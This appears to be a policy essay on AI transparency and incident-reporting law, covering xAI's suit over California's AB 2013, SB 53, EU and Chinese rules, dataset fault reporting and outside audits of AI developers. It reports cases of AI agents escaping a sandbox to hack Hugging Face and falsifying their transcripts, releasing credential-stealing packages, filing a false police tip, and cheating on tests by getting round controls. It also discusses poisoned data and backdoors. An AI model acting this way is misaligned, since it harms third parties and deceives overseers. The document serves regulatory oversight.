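xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It published a short summary of its own data the next day but argued that the law required more. The company asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending enforcement against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026.

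xAI first argues that its datasets are trade secrets and that forcing it to publish them takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes the company's claim that the law "hands competitors a roadmap". Bernal accepted that details of datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not identified any of its own. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the company had not even alleged that it used unusual datasets or cleaned them in a distinctive way.

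xAI would have a stronger case against a more demanding law. A rival learns almost nothing from a statement that Grok trained on public internet data, but it could save months of experiments if it knew the exact proportions of code, books and web pages. California can defend AB 2013 partly because the law requires so little.

The free speech argument matters more for other laws. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The outcome of a case depends largely on which test the judges apply.

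| Test | What the state must show |
|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny, which xAI wants on appeal | The law serves a compelling interest and fits it very closely |
| Intermediate scrutiny, which Bernal applied | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| The more lenient *Zauderer* test | The required statement is factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome |

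Bernal chose the intermediate test because he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, meaning roughly that they give customers facts about a product they might use. He said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. But he also thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning once both sides produced more evidence, for example on whether high-level summaries help anyone choose a product. If most summaries stay as vague as OpenAI's, xAI may be able to use them as evidence.

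The company also argued that the law is too vague because it doesn't define "dataset" and its list of topics is open-ended. Bernal noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He left open whether the law covers only data used for training or everything used in development. The legislature could easily settle that question, and should also make the list of topics complete.

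xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of the company's position and cited their court's recent rulings in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, as Popular AI reports. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the original case in the meantime, and the law remains in force.

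The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, but the court's reasoning could affect many other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if the judges apply strict scrutiny and find that AB 2013 fails it, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk. That would include the laws in California, New York and Illinois that require published safety frameworks. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws.

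The climate case may indicate which disclosures the judges will allow states to require. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let California make companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked duties to report indirect emissions and financial risks from climate change. AI laws should therefore be easier to defend in court if they require facts a developer already has, such as which datasets it used, rather than predictions about what might go wrong.

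### When a disclosure is impossible

Some disclosures are impractical even if they are constitutional. California's AB 412, a bill under consideration in June 2026, would make developers list the registered copyrighted works they train on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), republished by Techdirt, that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works. Owners can register some works, such as private software, without making them public, and a poem on a web forum usually carries no sign of whether it is registered.

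The objection is convincing for that duty, because a developer can't compare its data with a list that doesn't exist. But the objection doesn't apply to everything in a training-data summary. A developer knows, or could have known by keeping records, which datasets it downloaded, which filters it ran and when. It can also search for known abuse images, because lists of those exist. For each item, drafters should check either that the developer has the information or that somebody maintains a list to compare the data with.

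The foundation also warns that the bill would burden independent developers and charities, while large companies could hire lawyers. That is true of a duty to trace the legal status of every work, but it is a weaker argument against a short form about a developer's own choices, which Hugging Face and the Polish volunteers behind Bielik completed.

### Telling a regulator more than the public

Lawmakers could keep the public summary short and require developers to send the details to a regulator confidentially. This would protect trade secrets and avoid publishing instructions for getting past a filter. It might also be easier to defend in court. PPC Land explains that, in the Ninth Circuit, laws that make companies speak directly to the public generally face strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial, and that Bernal distinguished such laws from duties to report to the government.

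A summary designed for safety could divide the information like this.

| Subject | Public summary | Confidential file |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse images | Whether the developer compared every image with current hash lists, and when | The lists and settings used, and the number of matches |
| Dual-use biology | Whether it filtered the subject, and at which stages of training | The filter's settings, and the share of known hazardous papers it missed |
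| Data of unknown origin | Its share of the total | Which files it is in, and the extra screening they received |
| Purchased fine-tuning data | Its share of the total | The vendors, dataset versions and provenance records |
| Recalled datasets | Whether the developer used any | The affected items and models |

Few of the public entries would help a rival, and all are facts a developer could record as it worked. They would also give outsiders specific claims to challenge. If a company states that it filtered out virology at every stage and its model then answers advanced virology questions, a researcher can ask the regulator to look at the file.

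But keeping the files secret would require the public to trust a regulator that may have few AI experts, and a weak regulator could leave the files unread for years. The law should therefore make the regulator publish a yearly count of the files it has examined and the faults it found. Confidentiality also wouldn't remove developers' fear of copyright suits, because authors could still demand the same facts in court.

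### Answering questions about single documents

A developer could also run a service that tells people whether a particular document was in its training data. Neither the EU nor California requires this, but the European Commission recommends a limited version, in which developers tell copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest whether they used material from a website not on the published list.

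This would be useful to a novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book. The developer would have to decide what counts as a match, since the data might contain one chapter, a translation, or a long review that quotes the book. She could not reliably find out from the model itself. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* cites research in which models completed passages word for word even though the exact text was not in their training data.

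An open query service could create safety risks. An attacker who had planted 250 poisoned pages could use it to check whether the pages had reached the training set, and try again if they had not. Someone else could submit thousands of biology papers to find out which ones the developer had left out, and so get a list of the papers it considered most dangerous. Even confirming that an anonymous post was in a collection of patients' stories might reveal something about its author to a questioner who knew who had written it.

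Copyright holders and people asking about their own data could use such a service if they proved their identity and kept to a limit on the number of questions. Queries about hazardous material should go through the regulator or an approved laboratory. The service should also refuse questions about recently published pages, since an attacker would most want to check those.

### Explaining the reasons for data decisions

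Orr thinks that more detail about the contents of datasets would still miss the main point, because it wouldn't show why developers chose that data. Outsiders don't know how Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's crawlers find new pages or prioritise them. Orr cites research suggesting that such choices can favour older, well-connected, English-language institutions. A list of domains would show the result, but not whether the company intended it or considered alternatives.

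Developers' reasons for their data choices would also be valuable for safety. O'Brien and colleagues compared a strict biology filter with a milder one. A developer that chose the milder filter might have tested both and found no difference in the model's knowledge of weapons, or it might have wanted better scores on biology tests. The public summary would be the same in both cases, but the regulator would respond very differently if it knew the reason.

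A general duty to explain decisions would produce vague statements about responsible innovation, because a reason is easier to invent than a date or a file name. Developers would also have a stronger free speech argument against publishing their reasoning than against publishing facts. A narrower duty would work better. For a few decisions, such as where to set a hazard filter or whether to keep data of unknown origin, the developer would record the options it considered, the test results it had at the time and who made the choice. It would write this record before training began and send it to the regulator with the confidential file.

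## Reporting incidents and risks to the authorities

Safety frameworks, model reports and training-data summaries cover what a developer planned and did. The authorities need a separate report when a model does something nobody planned. A law has to specify what triggers that report, who files it and how soon, what it contains, who receives it, and what the recipient may do with it.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They advise lawmakers to be clear about whether a system is meant to help people learn from mistakes or to hold companies responsible for harm. Few systems do both, because a company that expects a fine has good reason not to report incidents. California's SB 53 has both aims. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues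 describe the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks, but it also requires reports and fines companies that don't file them.

### The Hugging Face break-in under state law

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently without any human telling them to. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible.

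Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR investigated independently and concluded in August that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

California, New York and Illinois share a four-part definition of a critical safety incident, although only California's law was in force at the time.

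| What the law covers | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or changing or stealing them, if this causes death or injury | No reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but no reported injuries |
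| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in some circumstances | Unclear |

An incident must meet all three conditions of the fourth part. First, the model must have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote their article, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. It has since emerged that some falsified their own transcripts, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, so the break-in probably meets this condition.

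The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, and as far as anyone knows it did not expect them to attack a real company, so the break-in arguably meets this condition too.

The last and hardest condition is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did, because the financial damage was limited and the incident was far from causing mass deaths. One could reasonably argue that it did, since a model escaping and attacking a stranger's computers is what one would expect to see before a much worse attack. But a company that doesn't want to report needs only a plausible argument that one of the conditions isn't met.

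Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer often can't tell whether an incident shows deception or greater risk until someone has investigated it. The state wants reports so that it can investigate, but the law makes the duty to report depend on what an investigation would find.

### The same break-in under EU and Chinese law

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. It defines these as incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a person's death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised the Act for leaving many of these terms vague or undefined.

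The definition fits the Hugging Face case poorly because lawmakers wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose, then reused it for general-purpose models. Nobody died, EU law does not classify Hugging Face as critical infrastructure, and the public record shows no sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining category is harm to property, but lawyers seem to read "property" here as physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

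The European Commission has tried to fix this through its guidelines, which also count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". One of the Commission's examples is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, so the wording evidently covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, uses similar wording. LawAI finds this reading convincing, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. It is also uncertain how far the Act applies to internal models like the main one in the break-in.

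OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June its agents breached an Australian government health portal, and OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the law may partly explain why the company reported one incident and not another.

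China's duty is much broader in one way. According to Wei and Heim, the 2023 interim measures require companies that provide generative AI services to report any "illegal content" to the government and to give users a way to report problems. A single banned political essay could trigger a report. But the measures apply to services offered to the public, so they would not have covered an internal test like OpenAI's, although Chinese cybersecurity laws might have.

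### Triggers that a developer can recognise

The break-in and similar incidents led Governor Newsom to issue Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026. The order gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including how to extend incident reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

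LawAI's proposals in response to the order would make four kinds of event reportable whether or not anyone suffers harm:

- someone gains access to unreleased model weights without permission, changes them or copies them out;
- a model gets round its developer's controls;
- a model carries out a cyberattack by itself;
- a model damages or disrupts critical infrastructure.

Developers would also have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage that a model materially contributed to through weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes, loss of control, or automated AI research. The 50-person threshold would no longer apply.

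These triggers are far better than the current ones because an engineer can recognise most of them on the day they happen. Wei and Heim describe a case where the rules were vaguer. US regulators failed to specify which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, and some carmakers denied that defects were related to safety. One later recalled cars for the same defects. Precise exemptions can fail too. Some states did not require companies to report stolen data if it was encrypted, so companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. After states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

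The second of LawAI's triggers could produce far too many reports. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks, and getting round a control is a common way to cheat. If a developer's agents carried out a million tasks a day and got round a control in one task in 10,000, the developer would have 100 incidents a day to report, most of them trivial. The law could require individual reports only when a model reaches a system it shouldn't have, hides what it did, or disables monitoring. For the rest, a quarterly count with a few examples would be enough.

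LawAI would also let Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, add new triggers by regulation. This is sensible because few lawmakers in 2025 would have thought to list an attack by hundreds of agents working together. Companies would be less certain about what they must report, but a few months' notice of each new trigger would reduce that uncertainty.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Wei and Heim cite one hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses can happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If AI is similar, a law that requires reports only after serious harm will miss most of the evidence about what is going wrong.

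LawAI would require developers to report near misses, along with anything else they think is material to public safety, public health or national security. Tying the second duty to the developer's own opinion makes it easier to follow, but a company could say it thought an incident was unimportant. Regulators could check that claim only by looking at what staff wrote to one another at the time.

Other industries mostly collect reports of near misses through voluntary systems. The most successful is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received over two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator and removes the names of the people who report, and the regulator generally can't use the reports to punish them. A system for US railways modeled on this one did much worse, with only 23 of about 800 companies taking part.

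AI looks more like the railways, because developers compete fiercely and already keep most technical details secret. Removing names from reports would also protect an AI company much less than it protects a pilot, who is one of many thousands. In January 2026, only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to be frontier developers under SB 53, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, so anyone could guess which company an anonymous report was about.

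A reporting system would therefore work better if developers had to report a few listed kinds of near miss, such as an agent escaping its sandbox but touching nothing outside, and the state could not fine them for the near miss itself. The state could still fine them for hiding it. Wei and Heim note a consensus among safety researchers that companies should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

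### Who has to report

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report incidents, whatever their revenue. The law encourages but does not require them to report incidents with their smaller models, though LawAI wants a duty that covers all of a frontier developer's foundation models. Members of the public can report through the same Cal OES portal. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

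The public is unlikely to use the portal much. Wei and Heim cite a European poll about faulty products, in which 81% of people with a problem told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. A company that offers a chatbot built on someone else's model is like the shop. The EU's code addresses this by requiring developers to tell such companies, and users, how to report incidents. A law could go further and make those companies pass on serious complaints within a few days.

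Employees can report risks and incidents that their employer would rather hide. METR explains that SB 53 gives special protection to California-based staff who assess or manage risk. Their employer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues that its actions pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe this. All California-based employees are protected when they report violations of the law to the authorities. Illinois may also protect people who report violations to the press, because one provision there doesn't limit who may receive the information.

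Many people who would notice a problem are not employees, though. Outside testers and labellers are often contractors, and some people may feel free to talk only after leaving. The state's recommendations, published on 18 November, would extend protection to contractors and former employees, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. Developers would lose a little control over trade secrets, but the law could limit that loss by protecting contractors only when they report to the authorities.

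### How soon

The table gives the deadlines in METR's comparison. The EU deadlines come from the code of practice, since the AI Act itself says only "without undue delay".

| Law | Incident | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Cal OES |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
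| Illinois, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| All three states | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| EU | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU | Serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
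| EU | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |

Short reporting deadlines make most sense when the authorities can still limit the damage. The EU allows twice as long to report a death as to report stolen weights, which seems reasonable because a thief can copy weights within hours, while investigators may need more than a week to work out whether a model contributed to a death.

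If OpenAI had first learned of the Hugging Face break-in on 16 July and had a duty to report it under each of these rules, its report would have been due on 19 July under a 72-hour rule and on 21 July under the EU code. California's 15-day limit would have allowed it until 31 July, which is far too long if the agents might still be active. The state's November recommendations would cut that limit to 48 hours.

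A 48-hour deadline would take engineers' time while they are still trying to stop the incident, because they are the people who could explain it. Wei and Heim suggest requiring a brief early report for severe incidents, with details later. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest a simple notice first whenever a full report would interfere with containing the incident. Reporting in these two stages makes the 48-hour deadline manageable.

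California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly can report late without breaking the law. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case where this would matter. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

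California's law almost certainly didn't require a report of the tip, because nobody was hurt and the tip showed no increase in catastrophic risk. The law's reporting section also doesn't require a developer to warn the owner of a system that its model has misused. It should require this, because the police could have found a believable false tip much sooner than Anthropic and had the most to lose from acting on it. A separate duty to warn the owner within 48 hours would take little work and would not depend on anyone's view of catastrophic risk.

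LawAI would deal with the late start by requiring developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. A court would have to decide what is reasonable, but a company that checked its agents' activity only every few months would have trouble defending itself.

### What the report contains

California requires very little information in an incident report. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. OpenAI could have met the last requirement with a sentence such as "Models in an internal test gained access to another company's systems." A developer that learns more later may update its report but doesn't have to.

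That sentence would leave most of the important questions unanswered. Arnold and Llerena list many of them, including how hard it was to escape from the sandbox, whether the instructions pushed the models towards breaking the rules, whether anyone had seen warning signs, and how long OpenAI took to notice and stop the attack. The answers could change what a regulator should do. Developers need better sandboxes if this one had an obvious flaw, but if it was well built, they may need to stop running such tests on computers that can reach the internet.

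Under the EU's code, developers should report much more. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items. Seven belong in the first report: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that the model was involved, the developer's response, and its recommendations to the authorities. A root cause analysis can come later, as can any related patterns the developer has noticed since release, such as near misses. If a developer doesn't know something yet, it records that the information is missing.

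The developer must also send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. That is a lot of paperwork for one incident, although the code lets developers group similar ones. This much reporting is justified for an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, but for a lesser one, California's short form would be enough, as long as the state could ask for more information.

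### Power to investigate

SB 53 doesn't let Cal OES demand a follow-up report or a technical investigation. LawAI proposes letting the office compel records and testimony, direct a developer to answer specific questions, examine the systems involved with outside experts, and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve the evidence for five years.

The state would bear much of the cost. It would need investigators who understand frontier models, and they could probably earn far more at the companies they investigate. Outside experts would help, but there are few of them and many have worked for developers. The state could save money by investigating only a few incidents a year. Developers would also be more careful about what they wrote down if the state could read it, which might make the evidence worse. Barring the state from using candid internal reviews to set fines might help.

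The US National Transportation Safety Board is a possible model. It investigates accidents but does not regulate anyone, and it lets outside parties take part in its investigations. Wei and Heim think this makes companies more willing to cooperate, partly because participating gives them access to information about the accident. They add that regulators sometimes have a reason to avoid collecting reports, because a long list of accidents makes the regulator look bad too.

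Cal OES can't fine anyone itself, but it may pass reports to the Attorney General, who can, so developers will treat it like a regulator. If California wants candid accounts of near misses, it should bar Cal OES from passing these accounts on for enforcement unless the developer lied in them.

### Who else learns about the incident

Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The public can't obtain them through a records request. LawAI points out that the law doesn't allow the state to share them with other developers exposed to the same failure, and that it is arguable whether other states may receive them. If a fault in widely used sandbox software let one company's agents escape, California could not share that company's report to warn other developers.

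Confidential alerts to developers would fix this. They could leave out the company's name and describe only the weakness, although the other companies would probably guess which company it was. An attacker could also learn of the weakness from a leaked alert, so the state should first give the software's makers a few days to repair it.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also give the governor and the Legislature a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. The summary will be useful only if companies report incidents. State law arguably did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in, so the first summary might leave out the most famous incident of the year.

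From January, one incident can lead to four reports, because New York and Illinois will have their own recipients in addition to Cal OES in California and the AI Office in the EU. California's law offers a partial solution by letting a developer follow a federal rule instead if Cal OES decides that the rule is at least as strict, even if the state then receives no report. A shared form would save more time. Wei and Heim mention the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes a single report of an oil spill or a railway accident and forwards it to the right agencies.

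The EU may also share what it receives with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. The US could therefore learn from officials in Brussels about an incident at a Californian company, even if California had no right to a report.

### What has happened since the executive order

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the recommendations that followed Executive Order N-9-26. A government agency wrote them with advice from four outside experts. They propose broader incident reporting, state safety standards, mandatory outside testing, the power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI that designs its own successors.

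None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law." The reporting requirement should be the easiest part to pass, because it would cost companies less than compulsory testing and OpenAI has called for common global standards.

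### Regular reports on risk

Incident reports come after something has gone wrong. Large frontier developers also send Cal OES summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every quarter. These summaries could give earlier warning, but SB 53 requires only a summary of "any assessment" the developer has made.

The word "any" causes a serious problem. Suppose a company tests every month whether its internal agents could escape its control, and finds some worrying results. It must describe its results to the state, while a company that runs no such tests has nothing to send and looks safer. The law thus gives companies a reason to assess less, or less carefully, as both LawAI and Arnold and Llerena point out. A developer's safety framework must cover risks from internal use, which limits how much the developer can cut back its assessments, but the developer writes that framework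 itself.

LawAI proposes replacing the summaries with quarterly reports with required contents. Large developers would have to cover every category of catastrophic risk, as well as automated AI research, and include models available only to selected outside users. They would also have to state whether any model had reached, or was likely to reach, a dangerous capability. If a risk rose substantially above the level in the last report, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the state.

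This would remove most of the benefit of not looking for risks, but a company could still fill each section with vague reassurance. The law should also require a few numbers that are hard to fudge, such as the hours of testing for each risk, the number of times agents reached systems they should not have, and the amount of computing the company used to automate its own research. California's November recommendations already include the last of these. A company that had not tested for a risk would have to write "not tested" and explain why.

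Regular reports may also improve the tests. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that tying assessments to a release date encourages developers to rush them, and that reporting on a fixed schedule saves time. The extra cost is modest for a company with over $500 million in revenue, since careful developers already do most of the work. The reports will be a greater burden on the state, which has to read them. If five companies each send 100 pages a quarter, one expert could read all 2,000 pages a year but probably couldn't check many of the claims.

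LawAI also notes that California may not share the current summaries even with the federal government. This makes little sense, because a report that a company's agents were close to escaping its control would matter at least as much to national security officials as to Cal OES.

### Reporting a faulty dataset

None of these laws requires a company that only sells or publishes data to report an incident. Suppose the vendor in the earlier example has sold its two million dialogues to 30 developers, then discovers that a labeller planted 300 poisoned ones. The vendor would have no duty to tell the authorities. The developers might not have one either, because a backdoor that nobody has used yet has caused no harm.

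The closest existing duty concerns child abuse images. Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires companies that offer online communication or remote computing services to the public to report apparent abuse material to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it. The section doesn't require companies to search for such material, and it leaves most of the report's contents up to them, which helps explain how Amazon could send hundreds of thousands of reports without saying where the images came from. The section may not cover a volunteer group that only publishes a list of links. It also doesn't provide for warning people who have already downloaded the same images in a dataset.

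A report for datasets would need a different trigger for each kind of fault. This draft applies once the creator has released a version of the dataset.

| Fault | Trigger | Recipients | Details to leave out of wider notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse images | A person or a child-protection organisation confirms a match | NCMEC or its foreign equivalent, the AI regulator, and everyone who has the data | Links to the images |
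| Poisoned data | Reasonable grounds to suspect that someone planted or altered items to change a model's behaviour | The AI regulator and everyone who has the data | The phrase that activates the backdoor |
| Restricted biology data | Someone without permission obtains a copy | The AI regulator and public-health authorities | The contents, and where to find the copy |

The duty to report poisoned data has to begin when the vendor suspects it. To prove that 300 dialogues create a backdoor, the vendor might have to train a model on them, and its customers could release several products in the meantime. Reporting on suspicion will cause some false alarms, but a vendor could mark a notice as unconfirmed and withdraw it later.

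The creator would send the regulator a short notice within 72 hours, the same deadline as the proposed recall notice to customers, and a fuller account within 30 days. The first notice would identify the affected versions and items, the likely cause, and the number of known buyers or downloads. The fuller account would explain how the fault got in and what else came from the same source.

Each developer would then have two weeks to tell the regulator whether it had trained a model on the faulty items and what it planned to do. The regulator would need this information as well as a recall, because deleting the dialogues from a dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. If 12 of the 30 developers replied that they had used the data, the regulator would know which models to test first. It could give those developers the suspected trigger phrase in confidence, because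 publishing the phrase would let anyone use the backdoor until the developers had fixed their models.

For free datasets, a hosting site such as Hugging Face could, with little effort, forward the warning to any logged-in user who had downloaded the dataset. The volunteer who made the dataset would only have to fill in one short form. Anyone else who found the fault should be able to file the form too, since a researcher at Stanford, not LAION, found the abuse images in LAION-5B.

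Whistleblower protections would need to cover this work as well. SB 53 protects a frontier developer's own employees, but a labeller who notices a colleague planting strange dialogues probably works for a vendor. The vendor might prefer to delete the dialogues without telling its 30 customers.

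## Checking the reports and penalising failures

Companies write most of the reports these laws require about themselves. A false report can do more damage than a missing one, because regulators may rely on it. To check a report, regulators can have someone audit the company or test the model and its data, and they can listen to employees who know what the report left out.

### Audits that check procedure

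Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an auditor each year to check whether it has followed the state's rules on safety frameworks and model reports. The auditor must understand frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on its findings. METR explains that the developer must give the auditor access to everything it reasonably needs, but may require the auditor to read it on the premises and take no copies.

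The auditor then reports whether the developer "substantially complied", explains any important departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the emergency management agency, which can ask to see the full version.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model for its ability to help someone grow a virus. An auditor can check whether staff ran the test before release, whether the model report gives the real score, and whether the right manager approved the result. But the company could still pass the audit if the test was so badly designed that even a dangerous model would score low, because the law doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the model is safe.

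The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom factories had chosen and paid routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were more truthful, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Illinois could copy this arrangement cheaply because it has only a handful of developers to audit, but it would first need enough qualified auditors to choose from.

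### The White House Accord

Six companies have promised outside audits sooner than Illinois requires them. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

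The accord's auditors have a more useful task than those in Illinois. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that they are to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. A good auditor could therefore try to get an agent past the monitoring, instead of checking that the company has a monitoring policy. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves.

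The auditors that AI labs have promised to hire have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December. The promises are also voluntary, although President Trump called them morally binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

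California could enforce some of these promises without a new law. SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so a company that wrote the accord's audit into its framework would be legally required to carry it out. Companies don't have to include the audit, and the risk of a fine gives them a reason to leave it out.

### What METR learned from checking Anthropic

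METR has already done some outside checking of this kind. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company did not intend. The three METR researchers read only Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight".

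Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An Illinois auditor might well have passed the same report, since Anthropic had carried out an assessment and published it.

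The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) leaves out some examples that METR saw, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could also have redacted METR's review or stopped METR from publishing it, but it did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

METR also checked Anthropic's claims about the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the February version in May and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. For the August version, METR got much more access, including internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in mid-July, but considers it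 plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic removed a lot from what METR published about this work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a fair concern, but the public then has to trust METR's reading of evidence it can't see.

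OpenAI allowed a similar visit on stricter terms. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public was given a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed the faults in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

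| Check | What the checker sees | What the checker decides | What the company can hide from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Everything reasonably necessary | Whether the developer followed the rules | Redacted passages, which the state can ask to see |
| White House Accord | Not specified | Whether the company's controls work | Not specified |
| METR's October review | Anthropic's internal report | Whether the evidence supports a claim of low risk | Any part of the review, or all of it |
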